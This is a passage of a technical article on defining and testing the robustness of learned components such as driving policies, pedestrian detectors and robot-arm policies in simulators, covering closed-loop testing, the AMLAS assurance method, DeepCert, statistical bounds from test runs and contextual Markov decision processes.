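# Defining and Testing the Robustness of Learned Components in Simulated Environments

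## Learned components, simulators and what robustness means

Robustness is an autonomous system's ability to keep meeting a requirement when the conditions around it change. Robustness became harder to establish once developers began to use learned components, which are parts whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. Nobody can tell from a neural network's weights what it will do in fog, so developers have to test it. They do most of this testing in simulators, programs that compute how a vehicle or robot would move in an artificial world and what its sensors would register there.

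Suppose a small driverless electric van delivers parcels in a town. Ordinary software plans its route and monitors its battery, while a neural network drives it. Many times a second, the network takes in camera images and the current speed, and outputs a steering angle and an acceleration. The network's policy is the rule by which it turns observations into actions. A run is one trip from the depot to a doorstep, on a real or simulated street, under one setting of weather, traffic and road surface.

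### The closed loop

Engineers first developed tests for learned components by working with image classifiers, which take in a photograph and return a label such as "pedestrian". Testing a classifier is comparatively simple. The tester runs it on thousands of labelled photographs and counts the errors. The label it gives one photograph does not affect the next photograph.

The van is different because its policy's actions affect what it observes next. If the policy steers a little too far to the left, the next image shows the street from a little too far to the left. Engineers call this closed-loop operation, and it allows errors to compound. A policy that learned by imitating human drivers has seen the street only from positions that human drivers reached. A first small error takes the van slightly outside those positions, where the policy's training helps it less, so the next error is likely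 to be larger.

An open-loop test replays a recording of a human drive and checks at each moment whether the policy would have chosen a sensible action. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that such a test scores the policy in situations an expert driver got into, while a closed-loop test uses the situations that the policy's own actions lead to.

Driving models that plan well from recorded moments can do much worse when they drive by themselves, as Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) found in *LaWanle* for ordinary turns at junctions. Four of the models they tested had scores on NAVSIM, a benchmark that mainly judges four-second plans made from single recorded moments, and produced acceptable plans for 86 to 95% of its turns. Gao and colleagues then let the models drive through turns by themselves in three simulators built from recordings of real streets.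 There, the same four models passed between 9 and 68% of the turns, depending on the model and the simulator, even though the pass rule was more lenient than NAVSIM's. Replays of the human drives passed 88 to 100%.

The loop accounts for at least part of this. For one model, Gao and colleagues checked how often its plan left a one-metre corridor around the human driver's path inside a junction. This happened on 2 to 3% of frames when the plan started from positions on the recorded drive, and on 12% when it started from positions the model had reached by itself. They also tested turns that a model normally passed, rotating the car by four degrees as it entered the junction. This caused failures in 3 of 17 turns, 5 of 27, or 14 of 44, depending on the model and the direction of the rotation. Shifting the car sideways by five centimetres caused one failure in 176 runs. The numbers are small,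 but the reverse experiment supports the same explanation. When the researchers corrected each plan for the car's current heading error, 36 of 71 failed turns finished without incident, against 3 of 71 when they applied the same correction in a random direction. A test on moments from a human drive could hardly have exposed this weakness, because the model never has to deal with a heading error it caused itself.

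### Performance and robustness

Suppose the van completes 99 of every 100 deliveries on dry spring weekdays. That figure measures its performance, which is how well it does in the conditions its developers expected. Its robustness depends on whether it still completes them in November, with a low sun, wet leaves and a trench across the road, which the spring figure does not establish. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes a method for arguing that a learned component is safe. Developers who follow it must state requirements for both performance and robustness. It gives flooded roads and failing sensors as examples of what robustness has to cover.

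Jensen, LaMacchia and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Robustness*, describe robustness as sustained performance when the task or the environment changes. They point out that some changes make the task harder for anyone. Heavy snow would slow down even a perfect driver, so a drop in the van's results is not necessarily the fault of its policy. They conclude that robustness is a matter of degree, and that one can only call a system more or less robust than an alternative.

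A further difficulty with "sustained performance" alone is that it includes consistently bad performance, such as a van hitting the kerb on every run in all weathers. For safety purposes, it is better to tie robustness to a standard. A component is robust if it meets a stated requirement while conditions vary along stated dimensions, such as light or road grip, over a stated range.

Whether a system is robust depends on the requirement. A van that drives at the same speed on ice as on dry asphalt is robust with respect to its delivery times but not its safety margin, and the reverse is true of a van that slows down on ice. This is a reason to distinguish robustness from safety, as Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) do in *Physical AI*, a survey of robots that use learned models.

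Waymo's driverless taxis have good average safety results but still have trouble in particular conditions. The company, which operates in several American cities, reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles (about 435 million kilometres). An outside study counted 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Yet on 11 November 2026 California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, as Sataua (2026) reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. Six days earlier, three of the cars had entered an active construction closure, and in a separate incident a car had tried to get around police vehicles that were controlling traffic. Similar incidents in May had already led to corrective changes, but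 the problem continued. The company said the recent incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

These facts are consistent. Waymo's published crash comparison covers surface streets but not freeways, so it has no bearing on freeway construction zones. Even if those zones were included, the average might barely change, because closures make up a small share of all miles driven. A policy can handle closures badly and still have an excellent overall record.

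Changes in conditions can be natural or adversarial. Glare, worn lane markings and a cyclist in an unusual costume are natural variation, because nobody arranged them to make the van fail. A sticker designed to make the network misread a stop sign is an adversarial input. Jensen and colleagues restrict robustness to natural change and note that work on adversarial change is more commonly called security or resilience. The distinction matters for testing. Testers can estimate how often glare occurs on the van's routes and weight the results accordingly. Past frequencies are a poor guide to attacks, because an attacker looks for any input that works, however rare it would be in nature.

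### Requirements, operating conditions and the assurance case

Before calling the van robust, a developer has to specify what it must do and in what conditions. A safety requirement is something a component must do, or must never do, to keep the risk from some hazard acceptable. In one example from Hawkins and colleagues, when the vehicle is 50 metres from a crossing, the detection component must identify pedestrians on or close to the crossing in their correct position. The operational design domain is the conditions in which the designers intend the system to operate. For the van, this might be streets in one town with a speed limit of 30 km/h, by day or night, in rain but not in snow. Failures in snow would then not count against the policy's robustness, provided that something reliably keeps the van in the depot when it snows.

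An assurance case, which many engineers call a safety case, is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system meets its safety requirements in a defined setting. Test results serve as evidence, but someone still has to argue that these tests, in these conditions, are relevant to the requirement in question.

### What a row of successes shows

Suppose the van completes all ten of its test runs. Its observed success rate is 100%, but its true success rate, p, may be lower. If the runs are independent, the probability of ten successes is p¹⁰, which is about 0.05 when p = 0.74. A van that fails on a quarter of its trips would therefore still complete all ten runs about one time in twenty. The tester can say with 95% confidence that the true success rate is at least 74%.

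One failure widens the uncertainty considerably. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), a paper on generating robot policies automatically, tabulates 95% intervals for experiments of ten trials. Nine successes are compatible with a true success rate of 60 to 98%, and ten with a rate of 72 to 100%. The lower end for ten successes is 72% rather than 74% because the table uses an approximate formula and allows for error on both sides. More runs narrow the range, but slowly. Supporting a success rate of at least 95% takes 59 runs without a failure, and supporting at least 99% takes 299.

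The "95%" describes the procedure, not the van. If many testers each ran such an experiment and computed a bound this way, at least 95% of their bounds would be correct, though any single bound is either correct or not.

The arithmetic also depends on how the tester chose the runs. *CORE-RL* (2026) gives a method for bounding a policy's probability of failure. The method requires independent runs drawn from the same distribution of conditions, and it resets the simulator to a fresh random state before each one. Ten runs down the same street behind the same bus provide closer to one run's worth of evidence than ten. The bound also holds only for the mixture of conditions from which the runs came. If all ten took place on dry roads, the 74% applies only to dry roads, and more dry runs would not extend it to wet ones.

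### Why developers rely on simulation

The same formula explains why developers cannot simply drive until they are sure. Let R be the probability of getting through one mile without a failure. To show with confidence C that the vehicle is at least that reliable, the number n of failure-free miles has to satisfy

1 − Rⁿ = C, and therefore n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R).

The RAND report *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this to road deaths. The United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013, so R is 99.9999989%. To demonstrate that reliability with 95% confidence, vehicles would have to drive n = 275 million miles (about 440 million kilometres) without a death. A fleet of 100 vehicles driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

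This is the most favourable case. If the vehicles do sometimes kill someone, Kalra and Paddock estimate that they would have to drive about 11 billion miles (18 billion kilometres) for a test to have an 80% chance of detecting a fatality rate 20% lower than that of human drivers. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, and the company states that this is still too little for a statistically significant result on fatalities alone.

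The argument is strongest for deaths, because they are rare. For reported crashes of any kind, the failure-free distance falls to 1.6 million miles, which a large fleet covers quickly. But the formula assumes that the failure rate stays fixed as the miles add up, and developers keep changing their software. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's cars today may differ from the ones that drove many of the recorded miles. Waymo pools data from different releases because, it says, splitting them would leave too few miles in each part to detect anything.

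The other reason to simulate is danger. A developer who wants to know what the van does when a child runs out from between two parked cars cannot safely stage the event or wait for it to happen on the road. A simulator can run it a thousand times in a morning, each time with a different gap between the cars. Developers can also use simulation to revisit past accidents. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its own driving software in place of the people involved. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026), a critique of a popular driving benchmark, states that safety confines closed-loop evaluation to simulation. This is a fair description of the period before a developer has good reason to trust a policy, but it is too strong as a general claim,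 because driverless taxis operate in closed loop on public roads every day.

Even so, a simulated mile is weaker evidence about real driving than a real one. Enough computers could simulate the 440 million kilometres quickly, but the results would apply only to simulated streets, which differ from real ones by what engineers call the reality gap. Kalra and Paddock list simulation as one of several supplements to road testing, and expect uncertainty to remain even with all of them. A simulator lets the van's developers do as many runs as they can pay for, in conditions they choose. They have to decide which of the endless differences between streets matter, and which combinations of them to test. After the runs, they have to work out what they can conclude about a real van in a real town.

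## How an assurance method turns input variation into requirements

AMLAS, a method published by Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York in 2021, gives developers a way to decide which differences in input matter. Developers start with the harm the whole vehicle could do, work out what the learned component must do to prevent it, and then list the conditions in which the component must do so. The method is mainly for components trained before use on a fixed set of labelled examples, such as a network that marks pedestrians in camera images. It fits a network that drives a van less well.

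### Six stages and one argument

AMLAS divides the work into six stages, and developers return to an earlier stage whenever a later one turns up a problem.

| Stage | What enters | What leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Safety requirements for the whole system; descriptions of the system, its environment and the component | Safety requirements for the component |
| 2. Requirements | Safety requirements for the component | Measurable requirements for the trained model; results of a check that they are valid |
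| 3. Data management | Requirements for the model | Data requirements and their justification; three datasets; a log of how developers made them; validation results |
| 4. Model learning | Requirements for the model; development data; internal test data | The trained model; a log of design decisions; internal test results |
| 5. Verification | The model; its requirements; verification data | Verification results and a log of the methods |
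| 6. Deployment | The model; system safety requirements; system and environment descriptions; operational scenarios | Results of tests in the complete system; a log of errors to expect |

Each stage also supplies part of the assurance case. The top claim is that the component satisfies its safety requirements in the environment described in stage 1. To support it, developers use the verification results to argue that the trained model meets each of its requirements, and the tests of the complete system to argue that it still does so inside the vehicle. They must also argue that their data and training process were good enough, since a test on poor data proves little. The argument assumes that the vehicle's engineers identified the right safety requirements, which has to be established separately.

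Developers train candidate models on the development data and use the internal test data to choose between them. They never see the verification data. If they did, they could fix the particular failures it reveals without fixing the general weakness behind them. The people who collect the verification data look for realistic ways to make the model fail.

Engineers have since applied AMLAS to a wildfire-detection satellite, an emergency brake for cars and a system that recommends sepsis treatment, according to the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. In the journal edition of the method, *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) count such studies as some evidence that people can apply AMLAS, but they were still investigating how well it works.

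### From a pedestrian crossing to a robustness requirement

Developers address input variation at the requirements stage, when they translate a rule about the world into something they can measure on a model. Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020), in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, derived the 50-metre rule for pedestrian crossings that AMLAS later used as an example. They started from the requirement that the car stop if a pedestrian is crossing, and chose 50 metres for a car that travels at 60 km/h and slows by about 20 km/h per second on a damp road. Braking takes about 25 metres, which leaves roughly a second and a half before the car must brake. The detector may miss a pedestrian in no more than one frame in five, and it must locate each pedestrian to within 50 centimetres of the true position.

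These performance requirements are accompanied by robustness requirements. Hawkins and colleagues define robustness as the ability to perform well on inputs that differ from the training data but resemble it. This definition is too loose to test because it does not specify how similar the inputs must be. Developers make it testable by listing the dimensions along which inputs can vary and giving each one a range.

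The guidance suggests three sources for the list. The first is variation within the domain, such as differences in patients' ethnicity or in pedestrians' height and gait. The second is external factors, such as the weather or the limits of a sensor. The third is what engineers already know about how their technology fails. For example, camera lenses get scratched over the years, and a detector trained only on images from new lenses may then perform poorly. This source is easy to neglect because image datasets rarely include photographs taken with worn equipment.

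Lighting shows how a single dimension passes through the stages. In one of the guidance's examples, a pedestrian detector must recognise whether a person is present with an accuracy of at least 0.93. The robustness requirement is that it performs as required across the range of lighting in which the system will operate, so it must meet the same accuracy threshold at dusk as at noon.

Developers then turn the range into a data requirement. In the guidance's example for an autonomous vehicle, they must gather images at all times of day and in different lighting: in sunlight, under cloud, by headlight on rural roads and by street light in town. If real images are scarce, they may alter existing ones to imitate other lighting, but they must justify the imitation.

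Gauerhof and colleagues checked JAAD, a public collection of driving videos, against requirements of this kind. Their car was meant for British roads, in daylight and variable weather. The videos included rain and snow but no sunsets, fog or variation in the sun's position, and most of the pedestrians were much closer than 50 metres. An average score on test images from the same videos would not have revealed these gaps, because those images lack the same conditions.

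Developers test the trained model on the internal test data. In the guidance's example, images with bright sunlight produce more errors than the rest, so the developers collect more such images. The verification team then tests the retrained model on new images, concentrating on the edges of the range. For the van's detector, the team might photograph people at a crossing with a low sun behind them and check whether accuracy reaches 0.93 on those images alone. Pooling them with the others could hide a serious weakness, because a detector that scores 0.95 on the nine-tenths of images taken in good light and 0.75 on the rest still averages 0.93.

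If developers have tested a detector only in daylight, the deployed vehicle has to measure the light and respond when it drops too low. In the guidance's example, the car hands control to a human driver. A driverless van would need another response, such as pulling over.

### DeepCert and the measurement of tolerance

A requirement of this kind divides lighting into a few categories. Engineers may also want to know how much disturbance a model can tolerate before it fails. *DeepCert* (Paterson, Wu and colleagues, 2021) proposed a way to measure this for image classifiers. Most research on robustness at the time concerned tiny changes to pixel values, which are useful for studying attacks. Fog, by contrast, changes nearly every pixel a great deal and may still leave a road sign legible.

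They described each disturbance by a level ε between 0 (none) and 1 (the maximum). If x is the brightness of a pixel, from 0 for black to 1 for white, and C is the colour of the haze, the hazy pixel is

x′ = (1 − ε)x + εC.

With white haze at ε = 0.5, a dark pixel of 0.2 becomes 0.6 and a bright one of 0.8 becomes 0.9. The difference between them shrinks from 0.6 to 0.3, and the sign fades into the background. For scenes whose range of brightness is too great for the camera, the formula is

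x′ = max(0, min(1, (x − 0.5ε) / (1 − ε))).

At ε = 0.5 this turns the same two pixels fully black and fully white, so any detail in the darkest and brightest areas disappears. For blur, each pixel becomes a weighted average of its neighbours,

x′ᵢⱼ = Σₖ Σₗ αₖₗ xᵢ₊ₖ,ⱼ₊ₗ,

where the weights α add up to 1 and follow a bell curve centred on the pixel. A larger ε widens the curve.

To find how much haze a classifier tolerates on one image, the program first checks that the classifier labels the clear image correctly. It then tries ε = 0.5. If the label is still right, the limit must be higher, so the program tries 0.75; if the label is wrong, it tries 0.25. Each trial halves the interval, and after nine trials the interval is narrower than 0.002. Repeating this for every image gives a curve of accuracy against haze.

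Paterson and colleagues drew such curves for six networks that read German speed-limit signs. The two best networks scored 98.8% and 98.4% on clear images, a difference of about 16 images out of 4,110. The first stayed ahead until haze reached about 0.7, but the second did better in thicker haze and under the contrast disturbance. Among the four simpler networks, the most accurate on clear images fell behind others with even a little haze. Another withstood haze fairly well but did badly under the contrast disturbance. A developer who chose by the clear-image score could therefore pick the wrong model for a foggy route. The researchers suggested that a vehicle might switch models as the haze thickens.

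The search works by halving an interval, which is reliable only if a classifier that has begun to fail keeps failing as the haze thickens. They found an exception by using a second method. For small networks, they could write the question "does any haze level up to p change the label?" as equations and inequalities and have a solver prove the answer. On 30 sign images, proof and search agreed for both networks they checked. For one image in a different collection, the solver found an error at ε = 0.072, whereas the search had put the limit at 0.365. The network mislabelled the image in thin haze, labelled it correctly in somewhat thicker haze and then failed again, and the search had missed the first failure.

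DeepCert is now an early example of its kind, and it used images only 32 pixels square. The 2025 edition of AMLAS includes it as a verification test for a stop-sign detector. In an illustrative graph, the detector's score falls below the required 0.90 once fog passes ε = 0.5. Paterson and colleagues reason that if normal operation brings less fog than that, developers may argue that the detector meets its robustness requirement. The difficult step is relating ε to real fog, because nobody can measure ε by looking down a street. Someone has to establish what level corresponds to, say, 50 metres of visibility. The haze formula also covers the whole image evenly, while real fog hides distant objects more than near ones. The 2025 edition also states that proof techniques did not yet scale to many of the networks in industrial use.

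### Splitting "lack of robustness" into goals

DeepCert produces a curve, but an assurance case needs a decision about whether the curve is good enough. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for making that decision. The method starts from a list of known problems with learned components, splits each problem into goals, and gives each goal a requirement that is either met or not. The paper's example is a driverless regional train with a network that marks the track pixels in camera images.

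They split lack of robustness into three goals. The first is an argument that deliberate attacks are irrelevant to this train. The project's risk analysis had judged such attacks very unlikely, and a team with expertise in safety, AI and railways has to approve the reasoning. The second goal covers the conditions in the operational design domain, which they group into sensor noise, lighting, weather, partial obstruction, geometric changes to the image, and faults such as dust or droplets on the lens. For each condition i, engineers prepare a dataset Dᵢ, usually by altering real images, and require

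PI(Dᵢ) ≥ vᵢ for every i,

where PI is a performance score and vᵢ is a threshold that reflects how likely and how serious the condition is. Because each condition has its own threshold, good results in sunshine cannot make up for bad ones in rain. The third goal is a search for weaknesses that nobody thought to list, followed by a test on the examples it produces.

The method makes disagreement more precise, since a critic can dispute one threshold or one dataset. Experts still have to set the thresholds, and the method does not yield a probability of harm, as Schnitzer and colleagues acknowledge. Their third goal, as worded, is for the analysis to show that there are no unknown weaknesses. A search cannot show this, because it may miss some.

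### Who decides that the list is complete

All of these tests depend on a list of conditions, which the developers draw up with experts in the field. In the assurance case, the developers must justify why the list is sufficient. A reviewer can reject their justification, but AMLAS contains no test for whether the list is complete.

Developers who follow the process will find it hard to notice an omission. Suppose the van's developers list rain, fog and glare but forget that shop windows reflect pedestrians. They derive their data requirements from the list and their tests from those requirements, so they could complete every stage correctly without ever testing a reflection.

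Hawkins and colleagues, who developed AMLAS, write that in an open environment it is very hard to state even a credible set of safety requirements, let alone a complete one. The 2025 edition of AMLAS describes the completeness of an operational design domain as still being researched. Part of their answer is to monitor the system after deployment. Paterson and colleagues report that a team who applied AMLAS to a system for diagnosing prostate cancer discovered a hazard only once the system was in use. The system could correctly identify cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. The team then revised its hazard analysis. Such monitoring does find omissions, but some of them may be discovered through an accident.

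In later work from York, *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) studied a lane-detecting network on an American highway. They start with one small part of the operational design domain, such as sunny weather, and write performance requirements for it. They then add further parts by changing one or more attributes at a time, until the parts together cover the domain. Robustness then means meeting the performance requirements in every part. Developers may drop an attribute that does not affect the network (air temperature may be one), but they have to record the decision.

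A reviewer can then challenge the omission, for example by pointing out that cold lenses mist over. This is an improvement on a list that doesn't record what its writers rejected. But the check compares the parts with the written description of the domain, so it cannot reveal a condition that the description also omits.

### Combinations of conditions

Even a complete list of conditions would leave open what happens when several occur together. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a vehicle using high-beam headlights in fog, on an icy road in the rain, while another vehicle approaches on the wrong side. They want the verification team to look for cases like this, which ordinary driving data will hardly ever contain.

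The number of combinations grows quickly as dimensions are added. The stop-sign example in the 2025 edition has six dimensions: rain, fog and glare with four levels each, and ambient light, obstruction and damage with three each. These give 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, and changing one dimension at a time from ideal conditions covers only 16 of them. The example requires images of every viable combination, but the only shortage it reports is of heavy-rain images, which concerns a single dimension. To get 59 independent successes in each combination, enough to support a 95% success rate, developers would need about 102,000 images without an error.

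Tests of single dimensions sometimes predict their combined effect well. On the JAAD videos, the detector that Gauerhof and colleagues trained had a miss rate of 8% for fully visible pedestrians between 100 and 200 pixels tall. The rate rose to 47% for fully visible pedestrians between 50 and 75 pixels tall, and to 26% for the taller group when they were more than three-quarters hidden. Adding both increases to the original 8% predicts a miss rate of 65% for pedestrians who are both small and mostly hidden, and the measured rate was 62%. Other pairs of dimensions may not add up this way. For example, a system may handle rain alone and low sun alone, but fail when sun on a wet road blinds the camera.

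Hawkins and colleagues accept that complete coverage is impossible for most practical systems. They ask developers to identify the missing combinations and explain why the gaps are acceptable. Shahbeigi and colleagues' approach helps organise this work, but its merged description of the domain can list both rain and worn lane markings even if no test included the two together. Developers therefore have to track combinations separately, and they can measure how well a chosen subset covers them.

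### When the component acts on what it observes

DeepCert relies on photographs that exist before the test begins and that each have one correct label, which haze does not change. For example, a 50 km/h sign keeps the same label in fog.

The right speed for the van, however, changes in fog. A driving policy that gave the same output in thick fog as in clear air would be dangerous, but a test that rewarded unchanged output would pass it. Even in good weather, there is often no single right answer. With a lorry parked ahead, the van could wait or pull out, and either might be safe. Scoring the van against one recorded human choice would count some good driving as failure.

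Testers also cannot collect the images in advance, because in a closed loop two policies that start on the same street in the same rain soon receive different ones. A verification team can still keep the street and the weather secret from the developers. A list of outside conditions, such as light and weather, also misses disturbances that the policy creates. For example, the heading errors that disrupted the driving models of Gao and colleagues arose from the models' own steering.

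Counting errors frame by frame becomes less informative too. The stop-sign detector must find the sign in 95% of frames taken within 80 metres of one. If testers pool the frames from many signs, a detector that misses one frame in twenty at every sign gets the same score as one that misses every twentieth sign completely. The first is probably harmless, since the vehicle has many chances to detect each sign, but the second sends the vehicle through junctions without stopping. Shahbeigi and colleagues address this by limiting how long errors may last. In their case study, the error in the car's estimated sideways position may not exceed 0.66 metres for more than 143 consecutive frames, except with a very small probability. They calculated that the network would need an accuracy of at least 0.973 if errors tend to persist from frame to frame, but settled on 0.889, partly because other parts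 of the system can compensate. The requirement depends heavily on assumptions about how one error leads to another.

AMLAS does include some closed-loop testing. In the deployment stage, developers run the complete system through scenarios such as a lane change or a roundabout, often in a simulator, and must show that the simulator represents the real environment well enough. Leaving these tests to the deployment stage is sensible for a pedestrian detector inside a larger system, because each image still has a clear correct answer. When the learned component is the driver, most of the behaviour that matters occurs in those runs, and the earlier stages have to change as well. Paterson and colleagues left reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, to future work. An adaptation called AMLAS-RL followed, and *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement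 Learning Components* (2025) identifies an overlap between the stages. Developers choose the reward in stage 4, but the reward influences which situations the policy explores and therefore the data it learns from. They were supposed to have settled the properties of that data in stage 3.

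## From varied inputs to varied environments

When a policy drives, two runs can differ in more than their images. The road may be slippery, the van may start on a hill, or the parcel may go to another street. Testers therefore need a description of the whole environment that covers these differences. Reinforcement learning has one that builds on the Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of acting step by step. At each step the environment is in a state s, such as the van's position and speed and the layout of the street. The policy chooses an action a, the environment moves to a new state s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a), and a reward function R scores the step. The policy usually receives only an observation, such as a camera image, which a function φ computes from the state.

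### What a context fixes

One such process describes one environment. To cover many, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use a contextual Markov decision process, which they define as

M = (S, A, O, R, T, C, φ, p(s₀ | c), p(c)).

S, A and O are the sets of possible states, actions and observations, and C is the set of possible contexts. The context c determines a run's distribution of starting states p(s₀ | c), dynamics T, observation function φ and reward R. The set of available actions is the same in every context. The last term, p(c), is the probability of each context. If p(c) matches how often each context occurs in real use, engineers call it the operational profile.

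Each dimension of variation changes one or more of these parts:

| Dimension | Part it changes | Effect on the van |
|---|---|---|
| Fog or darkness | Observations | Distant objects fade from the image |
| Road friction | Dynamics | Braking takes longer |
| Heavy rain | Observations and dynamics | Both of the above |
| Camera fault | Observations | Part of the image is missing |
| Route | Starting state and reward | The van starts elsewhere, and a different doorstep counts as success |

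The context can also include the policies that other road users follow. Kirk and colleagues treat simulation and reality as two sets of contexts within one larger process.

By definition, the context cannot change during a run. If a shower starts halfway through a trip, the context must include its start time. The policy may or may not observe the context. A camera can detect fog, but black ice looks like wet asphalt, so the van can detect the ice only from how the van slides. A policy that receives recent observations as well as the current one can infer ice from the sliding and slow down.

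It matters which part of the environment changes, because training on one kind of change may not help with another. *LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. The policies were vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and a written instruction and output movements. The study kept the tasks the same and altered 11 hardware properties, each at five levels of severity, with 500 runs per condition. The success rate pooled over eight models fell from 93.2% on standard hardware to 76.7% at the middle level and 50.9% at the highest.

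Two of the models, OpenVLA-OFT and OFT-Plus, shared a design, but OFT-Plus had extra training on altered scenes. When the researchers twisted the main camera, OFT-Plus succeeded in 86.7% of runs and OpenVLA-OFT in 70.1%. When they left the images unchanged and made the arm execute each command in a slightly rotated direction, OFT-Plus succeeded in 66.3% and OpenVLA-OFT in 67.3%. The extra training helped when the observations changed but not when the dynamics did.

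A tester also has to specify where a disturbance enters. When Cui and colleagues added mid-level noise to the hand position that the policies received, success barely changed (93.1%). When they fed the same kind of noise to the controller that moves the arm, an error of two centimetres cut one model's success from 96% to 47%. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), another benchmark built on the same tasks, reports that noise in the hand's position left models with 39% of their normal success on average. The two benchmarks tested different sets of models and may have injected the noise at different points. A label such as "position noise" is too vague to show which result applies to a given robot.

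### Named parameters and random seeds

Developers can generate contexts either by setting named parameters, such as a friction of 0.4 and a visibility of 50 metres, or by giving the simulator a random seed. A program uses this number to generate a complete street, with its bends, parked cars and lighting, and the same seed always produces the same street.

Procgen, a suite of video games that OpenAI published in 2020, is the best-known example of the second approach. A program generates each level of a game from a seed. In the standard procedure, researchers train a policy on 200 levels and then test it on levels from the full range of seeds. A policy that does well on the 200 and badly on the rest has overfitted to the training levels. This procedure was an advance on the earlier habit of testing a policy in the same environment where it had trained. But researchers cannot tell from the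 score whether the policy failed because of wider gaps, faster enemies or a different background, since nobody set or recorded these. Kirk and colleagues point out that an experimenter can adjust only the number of training levels in such a benchmark.

Suppose the van hits a kerb on the street generated from seed 4817. The street may have a tight bend, a low sun and a lorry near the corner. Finding out which of these mattered means changing them one at a time, which requires named parameters.

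Seeds can, however, produce arrangements that nobody thought to list. Missing such cases was the weak point of the assurance methods for classifiers. Seeds are limited by the program that generates the streets, so if it cannot draw reflections in shop windows, no seed will produce them. Kirk and colleagues recommend combining the approaches, with experimenters controlling the dimensions they want to study and seeds varying the rest.

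Even named parameters tend to cover what is easy to program. Of the 55 research environments in Kirk and colleagues' survey, 42 varied the starting state and 29 the observations, but only 19 varied the dynamics. Rearranging or recolouring objects takes less work than building a simulator with adjustable physics. Developers who borrow an existing benchmark may therefore learn a good deal about how a component handles unfamiliar scenery but little about how it handles changes in dynamics, such as slippery roads.

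### ★-Gen, a list of dimensions for robot arms

Someone still has to decide which parameters to name. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) presents a list called ★-Gen (pronounced "star-gen") for robots that follow written instructions. It starts from a base task, such as "put carrot on plate", and classifies each change to the task by what it affects. A change is visual if the robot's first images differ, semantic if the instruction differs, and behavioural if an expert would have to move differently. A change can be more than one of these, which gives seven categories. The categories contain 22 axes, such as "viewpoint", and each axis groups narrower factors, such as the camera's position.

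| Category | Axes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Visual | 4 | The sink is a different colour |
| Semantic | 5 | "Lift carrot and place on plate" |
| Behavioural | 2 | The carrot is heavier than it looks |
| Visual and behavioural | 5 | The carrot is smaller |
| Semantic and behavioural | 4 | "Put carrot in sink" |
| Visual and semantic | 1 | A cup has a new colour, and the instruction names the colour |
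| All three | 1 | A ball replaces the carrot, and the instruction asks for the ball |

The behavioural test shows when a policy's output should change, as the van's speed should in fog. In ★-Gen's terms, a recoloured sink is a purely visual change, which the policy should ignore, while fog on the road is a visual and behavioural change that requires a response. Surface friction falls on the "hidden scene" axis because it changes the correct behaviour without changing the first image.

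The researchers then built a benchmark with a real robot arm at a toy-sized kitchen sink. It had four base tasks and 55 altered versions, covering 13 of the 22 axes. They tested three models five times in each condition, for 885 trials in all. In the two tasks of moving a carrot or a knife to a plate, the models together succeeded in 27 of 30 unaltered trials. They succeeded in 21 of 30 with extra objects in view and 20 of 30 with a lower sink, but in only 7 of 30 with a new camera position and 3 of 30 with a smaller carrot or knife.

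Five of those seven successes with the new camera came from one model moving the knife. The same model failed all five trials with the carrot from that camera position. So even a precisely specified change can have opposite effects on two similar tasks. Five trials are enough to establish a contrast this large, but not much more, because five successes out of five support only the claim that the true success rate is at least 55%.

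Gao, Belkhale and colleagues also checked whether a model that does well on one axis does well on others in the same category. The average correlation was 0.84 among visual axes and 0.02 between axes in different categories. These figures are rough because there were so few models, but they suggest that a good result with a new background is some evidence about new object colours and hardly any about new movements. The correlation among semantic axes was −0.07, so even axes within that category need separate tests.

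In a second study, of 390 trials on a two-armed robot, one company's model could follow an instruction translated into another language, while two other models almost always failed.

The seven categories are exhaustive for any policy with these inputs and outputs, because they are all the combinations of three things. The 22 axes are not guaranteed to be exhaustive, and the researchers describe them as subjective and expect others to add to them. They also define each change as a single one, and tested pairs of changes only in a small supplement.

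A policy's score may hold steady under some change only because the policy ignores the input that changed. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) varied seven dimensions of the LIBERO tasks and found that rewording the instruction did relatively little harm. OpenVLA-OFT fell from 97.1% to 81.5%, compared with 37.2% when the arm started in a different position. With the instruction removed altogether, the model did about as well as before on one of the four groups of tasks. When the goal was changed from picking up the alphabet soup to picking up the tomato sauce, success dropped almost to zero, and the models tended to carry out the original task. Models that ignored the instruction lost little when it was reworded, because the reward stayed the same, but they failed when the reward changed with the goal.

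### Training contexts and test contexts

With a list of parameters, developers can state exactly how a test differs from training. They choose a set of training contexts, C_train, and a set of test contexts, C_test. The test measures interpolation if its parameter values lie within the range of the training values, and extrapolation if they lie outside it.

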